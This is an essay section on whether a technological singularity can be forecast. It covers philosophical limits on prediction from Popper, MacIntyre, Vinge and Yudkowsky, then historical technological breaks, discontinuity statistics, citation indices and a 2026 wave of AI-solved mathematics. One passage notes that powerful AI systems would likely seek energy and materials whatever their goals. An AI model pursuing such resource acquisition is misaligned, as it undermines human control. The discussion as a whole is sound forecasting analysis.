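The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Popper found it convincing in itself, since people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. Suppose a professor tells a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam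 contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show that people will discover anything important. The objection is logically sound, but experience easily supplies the missing evidence, and the article accepts that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge. If the premise relies on experience, however, it is a generalization that can have exceptions.

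The date of a discovery can sometimes be forecast even when its content cannot. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a four-digit lock can try all 10,000 possibilities. At five seconds each, she will know the combination within fourteen hours, although she cannot name one digit of it now. Her forecast works because she knows how many possibilities there are and that one of them opens the lock. AI researchers do not know how many possibilities they would have to try, and they have no guarantee that any of them will work.

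Popper admitted that his brief argument was not a logical proof, but said he had one. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface as saying that the proof shows no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "by scientific methods, its own future results". Intuitively, a predictor that worked out its result early would already have the result. An outside observer with a faster computer might escape this limit, but humanity has no outside observer. The limit applies to the content of the result, however, so a computer searching for the lock's combination could still predict when it would finish.

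Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that growing knowledge may influence them. In a singularity, growing knowledge would influence almost everything, so this restriction exempts little. But he accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. The claim that progress will accelerate if AI systems take over AI research has this form, so Popper's argument does not rule it out.

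### MacIntyre and the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed Popper's second premise in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that she has just invented the wheel herself, so nobody will invent it in the future.

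According to this argument, predicting an invention requires saying what it is. If the concept is radically new, saying what it is amounts to inventing it, so nobody can predict it. MacIntyre limited the argument to radically new concepts, which excludes inventions like the flying machine. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because he already had the ideas of a bird and a machine and only needed to combine them.

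The wheel suits the argument unusually well because anyone who can describe a wheel can probably get one made. Most technologies are conceived long before anyone can build them. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to build a set. Good likewise described what his ultraintelligent machine would do but had no design for it. His machine resembles Verne's by MacIntyre's own test, since it combines the familiar ideas of a machine and of cleverness. The argument therefore permits a forecast that such a machine will exist, but not a full account of any radically new idea that the machine depends on or later produces.

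A forecaster can also describe an invention by its purpose. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted, without describing a wheel, that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

MacIntyre added an argument based on a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church, who had proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that no program could identify formulas that mathematicians have not yet proved but will prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's theorem excludes only a procedure that is right about every formula. MacIntyre's program would have to identify only some of them, and a forecaster who is right nine times out of ten needs no such procedure. The ten-year limit also makes the problem finite, since only so many proofs are short enough for anyone to write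 down in that time. In principle a program could check them all, though it would take far too long in practice. MacIntyre acknowledged that logicians disputed this part of his case, and he did not claim to have proved that the future must stay unpredictable.

He thought computers able to make decisions and compete with one another would face the same limits as people. If so, the machines driving an intelligence explosion could not fully predict its later stages either.

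### Vinge's prediction horizon

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments cover new knowledge of any kind, including ordinary discoveries by human scientists, but Vinge's depends on who makes the discoveries. In his 1993 talk, he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded" and said science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He did not think speed alone would create such a wall. In his terms, a humanlike mind running a million times faster would be only weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as a person's does from a dog's. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

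Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof works only if the person has to predict every decision. A child can predict many of a perfect player's moves in noughts and crosses, and anyone can predict a chess move when only one is legal. The proof also works only if the person predicts by thinking alone. Someone with a second copy of the system could run it and read off the answers without being clever. Yampolskiy therefore limits his claim to the precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

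Vinge's limit on prediction also applies only once superhuman minds start making the decisions. Until then, the people building AI are no smarter than the people forecasting what they will do. Vinge could therefore predict when the singularity would happen without contradicting his view that its aftermath is unpredictable.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky's best-known reply concerns the chess champion Garry Kasparov. An amateur playing Kasparov cannot predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does. But the amateur can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could not predict each turn, but he knew the car would end up at the airport. Writers on the website Arbital, whom Yampolskiy quotes, call this combination Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes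 more capable, observers grow less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome.

Both examples rely on knowing what the agent is trying to do. The passenger had told his friend the destination, and the rules of chess define winning. They also rely on a bounded setting. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a strong chess program has strategies on the board that a novice cannot imagine, but the novice knows that the program will not knock the board over. After a singularity, the goals might be unknown and the setting would be the whole world, which people understand only in part. An advanced AI system might exploit facts that nobody else had discovered. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people with the same brains would be able to do in the twentieth.

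The reply also works less well for scientific problems than for chess. Kasparov had a long record against weaker players, and every game has a result, but an unsolved problem may have no solution of the kind people are looking for. One can reasonably predict that an AI system will solve such a problem without knowing what the solution will be, but only with some evidence of how the system does on problems of similar difficulty.

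Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its goals. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. Engineers could work out that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, nearly any ambitious goal takes energy and materials, so the forecast that powerful AI systems would try to acquire these resources depends relatively little on what their goals are.

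### The 1998 debate

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to criticize Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered, and an open debate followed by email. Vinge said the most common complaint was about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought some things about the world after a singularity were fairly predictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economic theory should predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that people could forecast the outcome from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, since it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to fit those values. If only a few sets of values were plausible,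 forecasters would have only a few possible worlds to consider.

This last proposal assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake. He also saw that knowing the values might not be enough, since people could know that a superintelligence would maximize pleasure and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter does so.

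Michael Nielsen, another contributor, proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Such forecasts are much safer than forecasts of what will happen, because they hold however clever machines become, as long as present physics is right about the limits they rely on. But they rule out very little, because today's computers are so far from the physical limits that a civilization could transform the planet without coming near them.

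Hanson disputed the comparison between people facing superhuman minds and goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so somebody could probably explain even a very different mind to them. Groups of people can also manage systems too complicated for any one member to understand. He expected our ability to foresee the future to weaken gradually the further ahead we look, as it usually does, with no sudden cutoff.

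Hanson's case about understanding is fairly convincing, but people can understand an idea without having been able to foresee it. Priestley could have learned Lavoisier's chemistry despite Kuhn's incommensurability, but that doesn't mean he could have predicted it. Similarly, people might follow each discovery after a singularity, with some help, and still be surprised by every one.

Vinge had no decisive answer to Hanson, and restated his claim more mildly, saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson objected little to this version. Vinge kept the stronger claim only as an intuition, and gave a reason to doubt it, which was that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but supported by extraordinarily good intuition.

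Vinge also suggested signs by which people might see a singularity coming. Repeated failures of large software projects would show only that it might never arrive, since some would fail in any case. He thought programming methods might be a better guide. He would bet against a singularity if they stayed deterministic, but thought one likely if engineers began to build their most powerful systems by less deterministic, more biological methods. In that case, the best descriptions of such systems in ten or fifteen years might come from biology. He guessed well about method, if not necessarily about the singularity, since developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. These signs would appear before a singularity, so Vinge could look for them without giving up his view of what lay beyond it.

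In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked more systematically what could stop an intelligence explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) summarizes his three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles include limits to intelligence, diminishing returns and a failure to take off. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that improves itself does not improve other abilities. Manifestation obstacles include disasters, active prevention and disinclination. Chalmers's forecast is therefore conditional, since an explosion will happen unless one of these obstacles prevents it. It gives no date, but it identifies the obstacles that forecasters should examine. Both Chalmers and Hutter considered disinclination the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one, so in their view the main uncertainty was what people would choose to do.

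### The view from outside and the view from inside

The computer scientist Hutter questioned whether everybody would agree on what an intelligence explosion looked like once it happened, as the arguments so far have assumed. He distinguished outsiders, who are biological people living at normal speed, from insiders, who are software minds taking part in the explosion.

He starts from an argument he credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years as long as people do the research. Software minds equal to people then take over the research. They also need two years per doubling, measured in their own time, but each doubling makes them think twice as fast.

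| Outsiders' years since the takeover | Insiders' years since the takeover | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 8 | 16 |

This growth is exponential by the insiders' clock, doubling every two years, but hyperbolic by the outsiders' clock, becoming infinite four years after the takeover. The form of the transition therefore depends partly on whose time one uses. If the insiders' whole environment speeds up with them, they will notice no change unless they look out at the real world, which will seem to be slowing down.

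Hutter argues that outsiders would see activity in the computers accelerate until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record it and study it in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their recording equipment would be too slow as well. Efficient minds would also compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter thinks outsiders could still measure some coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, but doubts they would connect these with intelligence. In his caricature of the two extremes, insiders notice nothing and outsiders see only noise, so an intelligence explosion could happen without anybody observing it.

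However, if the machines spread outwards by turning more and more matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would certainly notice. Hutter's unobservable explosion is therefore possible in a closed virtual world, but less plausible for AI that also runs factories or discovers medicines.

A forecast of explosive growth in "intelligence" also means little until the forecaster says how to measure it. Hutter and a colleague had defined intelligence as average performance across all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. On this scale intelligence cannot become infinite. But if *I* is the score, one could equally report 1/(1 − *I*), which has no upper limit. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 then becomes a rise from 10 to 100. Hutter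 found the original scale more plausible, since a tiny gain in the score hardly looks like an explosion, but he allowed that tiny gains might decide who wins a competition.

### Dates, rates and probabilities

These arguments are strongest against detailed forecasts of what the new ideas will be or exactly what a superhuman mind will do. They are much weaker against forecasts of totals and rates. MacIntyre himself accepted that researchers had explained how often certain types of discovery occur in particular periods. One can estimate how many patents inventors will file next year without describing any of the inventions.

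Physicists have shown that this kind of coarse prediction can work even where detailed prediction fails. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these systems, the only way to find the exact pattern seems to be to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of them. A society is much messier than a grid of cells, so the result does not show that coarse prediction works for societies.

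MacIntyre would not have accepted probabilities as a way around his objection to prediction. He argued that statistical laws in physics state the conditions under which they hold, while generalizations about society do not. Someone who gives a singularity a 30 per cent chance by 2030 has no such law to rely on. A probability can still be useful without a law if the forecaster has a good record on comparable questions, but such questions are hard to find for the singularity.

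One of MacIntyre's examples supports aggregate forecasting more than he intended. He cited a 1975 study by Smyth and Ash, who found that sophisticated economic forecasts for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were less accurate than naive rules such as assuming that growth would match its average over the past ten years. MacIntyre used this to show how poorly the experts had done, but the naive rules that outperformed them were also forecasts. Such rules work only as long as the future resembles the past, which limits their use for forecasting a singularity.

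Whether the in-principle arguments apply to dates is harder to determine and open to dispute. It depends on whether AI that can do all AI research requires a radically new concept, which philosophy cannot settle. If it does, MacIntyre's argument applies to the date as well, because nobody can say how long it will take to find an idea that nobody can yet describe. If such AI requires only larger and better versions of present methods, the date depends mainly on engineering and money.

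People's decisions also affect the date. MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict the outcome of a decision they have not yet made, or how that decision will change what others do. Decisions are even harder to predict when rivals conceal their plans, as AI companies and governments have obvious reasons to do. A forecast can also help make itself false. McDonough observes that Marx's published account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists a handbook for preventing the revolution he predicted. A widely believed date for the singularity could similarly lead governments to slow AI research, or companies to speed it up.

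Finally, forecasters may not know which event they are forecasting. MacIntyre mentioned a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg that a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start how long the battle will last, where it will take place and which units will fight, whereas Lee did not know that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. Two researchers who simulated the Vietnam War in 1968 faced a similar problem when the Tet offensive upset their predictions. They wondered how to include its causes in future studies, but MacIntyre replied that no complete list of relevant factors exists at the outset of such a complex situation.

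## Which past breaks were foreseen and how the others were recognised

If it is logically possible to forecast the date of a technological break, we can check against history how well people have done it. A few people anticipated particular breaks, usually without predicting a date. Far more often, historians and statisticians identified a break long after it had happened.

### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association about splitting the atom. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), he said that experiments had shown the hope of releasing its energy to be "moonshine". The newspaper left out that Rutherford had limited his remark to the means and knowledge of the day.

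His claim was right with that condition included. Physicists were firing protons and alpha particles at atoms, and the nucleus repels both because all three are positively charged. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the atomic bomb, explains that even fast particles hit a nucleus directly only about once in a million tries. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting at birds in the dark in a place with few birds.

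Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany for London, was irritated by the speech. By his own account, he was crossing a street that autumn when he thought of a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. If each reaction causes *k* others on average, a single reaction leads to *k*ⁿ reactions in the *n*th generation. The eightieth generation contains about 10²⁴ reactions when *k* is 2, but the process dies out when *k* is 0.9.

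Szilard conceived of a neutron chain reaction five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, but he did not know which element would sustain one, or whether any would. The patent he applied for in 1934 describes carbon and beryllium passing neutrons back and forth, some of them in bound pairs that nobody had observed. It also suggests that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, though that reaction absorbs energy instead of releasing it. A draft claim named uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilard removed it from the final version. A competent physicist who read the patent in 1935 could reasonably have ignored it. Few could read it, because Szilard asked the patent office to keep it secret and it was not published until 1949.

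In 1933 Szilard could say what would follow if a suitable element existed, but he had no basis for a date. The date depended on a discovery that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made in Berlin in December 1938 while looking for something else. It could easily have come sooner. Enrico Fermi almost certainly split uranium when he bombarded it with neutrons in Rome in 1934, but he misread the result. The most accurate date came from a novelist, H. G. Wells. In *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard had read shortly before he left Berlin, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933. Wells had no method for choosing that year, so his close guess doesn't show that anyone could have calculated the date.

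After the discovery of fission, physicists could answer the remaining questions by measurement, though they still disagreed about the odds. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* tells how Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction. Fermi replied "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, and when pressed he put it at 10 per cent. Fermi produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction under a Chicago grandstand in December 1942. Wattenberg (1993) notes in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that this was nine years after Rutherford's remark. By then, Fermi's team could predict roughly which layer of graphite and uranium would make the pile self-sustaining, by counting neutrons as they stacked the layers.

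The useful forecasts therefore came late. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion resembles Szilard's position in 1933 more than Fermi's in 1942, unless somebody can measure the equivalent of *k* for AI research. Szilard is also an unusually favourable example, because people remember him for being right and nobody has kept a list of the other speculative patents of the 1930s.

### The Industrial Revolution

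The leading economists of the time hardly noticed the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines began commercial work, but his famous example of productivity was a workshop where ten people divided up the work of making pins. He expected a country to stop growing once it had all the riches that its soil, climate and situation allowed. Malthus in 1798 and David Ricardo in 1817 also thought that limited farmland would eventually stop growth. Ricardo added a chapter in 1821 on whether machines harmed workers, but he did not suggest that machines might let incomes rise indefinitely.

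The name "industrial revolution" came later still. French writers compared the changes in industry with their own political revolution. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui used the phrase in 1837, and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845. It became common in English only after 1884, when Arnold Toynbee's Oxford lectures on the subject appeared in print, about a century after the changes he described had begun.

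Historians then spent another century arguing about how abrupt the Industrial Revolution had been. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head barely grew between 1760 and 1780, then rose by about 1.1 per cent a year until 1801 and by 1.6 per cent a year until 1831. That looks like a sharp break around 1780. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts lowered the estimates for the two later periods to about 0.35 and 0.5 per cent a year. Income doubles in 43 years at Deane and Cole's rate for the early nineteenth century, but takes more than 130 years at Crafts's.

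Much of the difference came from how economists averaged across industries. Cotton was growing extremely fast but was still a small industry. Suppose cotton output grows by 8 per cent a year and all other industrial output by 1 per cent. If cotton makes up a twentieth of industry, total output grows by 1.35 per cent, but a statistician who mistakenly gives cotton a weight of a fifth will calculate 2.4 per cent. Knick Harley argued in 1982 that the older indexes had made roughly this error, and he and Crafts defended the slower estimates together in 1992.

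The revision makes it easier to understand why Smith's successors missed the Industrial Revolution. On Crafts's figures, average income rose by less than 8 per cent in the 21 years after 1780, and bad harvests and war could easily have hidden a change that small. But Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages conceal upheavals in particular regions and in the work of women and children. Both sides can be right, because the transition was abrupt in a Lancashire cotton town and gradual in the national accounts. A forecast of its form would therefore have needed to specify whether it described particular regions or the national economy.

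### How a statistical test dates a break

Economists who want to date a change in growth often use a structural-break test. In its simplest form, the test starts with a series, such as yearly growth rates, and a candidate year for the break. The economist fits one average to the whole series, then fits separate averages to the years before and after the candidate. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the economist measures how much the second fit reduces the errors. The economist repeats this for each possible year and takes the year with the largest reduction as the estimated date.

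The last step is to check that the improvement is bigger than chance would produce. Searching many years and keeping the best one makes a large improvement more likely to appear by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the higher thresholds in 1993. In the simple case above, the change has to be about three times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) instead of the usual two.

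The test needs data from after the break, as a simple example shows. Suppose growth has averaged 2 per cent for a long time, with random yearly swings of about 2 percentage points, and then rises permanently to 4 per cent. After *n* years, the standard error of the new average is 2/√*n*, so the 2-point change equals one standard error after a year, two after four years and three after nine. Even when growth doubles, convincing evidence typically takes nearly a decade to accumulate. The standard version of the test also excludes breaks in the first and last 15 per cent of the data, because too few years lie on one side of them. In a sixty-year series, this rules out the last nine years.

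A bigger break shows up much sooner. If growth jumped from 2 to 20 per cent, the change would equal nine standard errors after a single year. So the slowness of these tests is a serious problem for recognising a gradual acceleration but a much smaller one for an explosion. However large the jump, though, it takes more than one year of data to tell whether growth has reached a new rate or jumped once and gone back to the old one.

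### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt to count such leaps. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

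*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to chess programs. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Many came from trends so noisy or sparse that the jump meant little. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The paper describes these events and suggests why they happened.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Likely cause |
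|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting cable after the first failed |
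| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | An army's wish to frighten Paris |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Heavy demand and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
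| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rocket range reached the width of the ocean |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | A new class of material |

The missile is the clearest case of a jump that could have been forecast from trends. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the earth, an unpowered projectile needs a speed of √(*gd*) to cover a distance *d*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which requires roughly 5 kilometres per second, more than thirty times the speed of the fastest transatlantic aircraft in the data. A slower missile would have fallen short, so the first one to cross had to beat the record by a wide margin, even though rockets had been improving step by step. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have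 foreseen this. Transatlantic flight followed the same pattern, since aircraft were faster than ships years before they could fly far enough to cross.

AI could produce jumps in this way if a task is worth nothing until a system can complete all of it. A forecaster would then learn more from the hidden trend, such as the share of the task that systems can complete, than from the record itself.

The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve one expects. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in. Against a straight line or an exponential, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the size of warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Nothing much happened at that date,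 and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps in each of 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in each of the other 22 trends. This may be because a single determined builder can break a record that few others are trying to break. If so, narrow AI benchmarks should jump more often than broad measures of AI's contribution to the economy.

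Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. The researchers found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American syphilis deaths after penicillin, or in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The printing press had a clearer effect on the pace of growth. Western European book production doubled about every 104 years before it and about every 43 years afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this quick observation needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in AI performance would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

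About a third of the trends AI Impacts examined contained a large, robust jump. It treats its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. However, it could also have missed real jumps, because it examined some trends only for short periods and some early data were poor. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend but accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. If AI produces a century of ordinary progress in a decade, the share of progress is a better guide than the rate per year, and it makes jumps look considerably less rare.

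### Finding scientific revolutions in citations

Records of speed or height don't help identify scientific revolutions, because a new theory has no obvious unit of measurement. The most popular tool for following up Kuhn's suggestion about citations is the disruption index. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017, and others soon applied it to scientific papers. It is based on the idea that if a paper replaces earlier work, later authors will cite that paper and stop citing the work it built on.

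The formula is *D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ), where *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper being scored but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, then *D* is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score of 1 means the paper has completely displaced its references in later citations, and −1 means every later paper cites it alongside them.

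Researchers have used the index to ask whether revolutions are becoming rarer. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) measured papers and patents five years after publication and found that average scores had fallen substantially over the decades. This seems to count against the expectation of accelerating change. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that the fall reflects citation habits. Reference lists have grown much longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one item on the list, which pushes scores towards zero. Other critics attributed the fall to papers whose references were missing from the databases. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) excluded such papers and still found a decline. It also counted nearly a hundred studies that had reported one, some of which did not rely on citations. A decline of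 some kind therefore seems fairly well supported, but the index cannot show how much of it is a decline in revolutions.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise deeper doubts about what the index measures in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They point out that a paper can score 0.33 when the calculation includes only three later papers. They also reanalysed data from a study in *Science* and found that the countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5 per cent, and Nigeria, at 56 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for China. A more likely explanation than greater innovation is that researchers in small or underfunded systems cite differently, for instance by replacing international references with local ones.

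Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested the index on 10.7 million papers. They measured how often it ranked a paper associated with a Nobel Prize or another honour above a paper drawn at random from the rest. Guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time. The original index averaged 47 per cent across five kinds of honour, while a plain count of citations averaged 95 per cent. The comparison favours citation counts, because honoured papers tend to be famous and a prize-winning discovery need not overturn anything. Even so, an index meant to identify revolutionary work should beat guessing. Some of the newer versions do, but none of the eight indices tested both beat guessing consistently and added much to what citation counts already show.

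Even if the index worked, its scores would take years to settle. Chen, Bornmann and Bu (2025), in *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows*, followed papers in four fields and found that scores were still unstable after three years. After ten years, more than 80 per cent of papers had their final classification as disruptive or not. Extreme cases emerged sooner, with 60 to 80 per cent identifiable within five years. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) describes two papers from 1991, one of them Sumio Iijima's on carbon nanotubes, whose scores seem not to have fully settled even after 15 years.

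Anderson and Tushman's four-year wait to confirm a dominant design was short by comparison. In an intelligence explosion, the science could change several times before citations to the first change had stabilised. AI systems would probably also write many of the papers, and nobody knows whether they would cite as people do. Historians might use citations to date such a transition, but people living through it would need faster measures.

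### Mathematics in 2026

Counting solved problems is much faster, and mathematics had a break of this kind in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and found that 32 had been solved in the previous six months. The most solved in any earlier year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in all of 1992 to 2025. The break is clear without an elaborate test, because the earlier rate of less than one solution a year implies about half a solution in six months.

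Much of the wave arrived on 6 October, when OpenAI posted solutions or partial results for 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions to conjectures. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

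Mathematicians did not foresee the break far in advance, but they recognised it within days. In early August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from the problems of one man, Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what made those problems unusual. Two months later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses to the October release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems.

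The break's consequences are less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow if mathematicians absorbed the ideas. The count of famous problems solved will also soon stop being informative, because at the pace of those six months the remaining 68 would run out in about thirteen months. After that the count would drop to zero even if AI kept improving.

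Some people had predicted when something like this would happen. In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that the AI of 2026, properly used, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. He got the year right, and Alpöge's proof fits his description well, but "co-author" understates a system that solves hundreds of problems in one release. Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who had long worked on automated reasoning, came closer to predicting the scale. In early 2024 he moved his target date for a superhuman AI mathematician from about 2029 to 2026. He was right about finding solutions to open problems, but whether AI is also superhuman at choosing problems and building theories is a separate question.

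Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more cautious. In March 2025 he offered three-to-one odds that AI would not be able, by 2030, to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. The October results make it very likely that he will lose, years before the deadline. His odds gave AI about a one-in-four chance of succeeding, so losing would be only weak evidence of poor judgement. In an interview that was online by March 2026, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he discussed whether AI could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and that question was answered within the year.

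Two of the three forecasts gave good dates, but this record is less impressive than it seems because people made other forecasts too, and the ones that came true are more readily remembered. None of the three described the shape of the wave. Someone who fully accepted Szegedy's date could still have expected the number of famous problems solved in a year to rise only from four to six or eight.

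## Dates drawn from long-run growth curves

Tao and Szegedy based their dates on what they knew about AI and mathematics. Other forecasters fit a curve to past population or economic output and extend it, which gives them the shape of future growth as well as a date. The most famous forecast made this way was that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but about 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

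### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. In 1960 they fitted the estimates to a simple formula:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)ᵏ

Here *N* is the population in year *t*, and *t*₀ is the blow-up date. The best fit gave *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The choice of Friday the 13th was presumably a joke, since the stated error was five and a half years either way. But the curve fit the population data closely, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over two thousand years. Because *k* is so near 1, the population doubles each time half of the years left before *t*₀ pass.

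Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a reason to expect this shape. Crowding usually slows the growth of animal populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the researchers supposed that a larger human population might cope better with its environment and grow faster.

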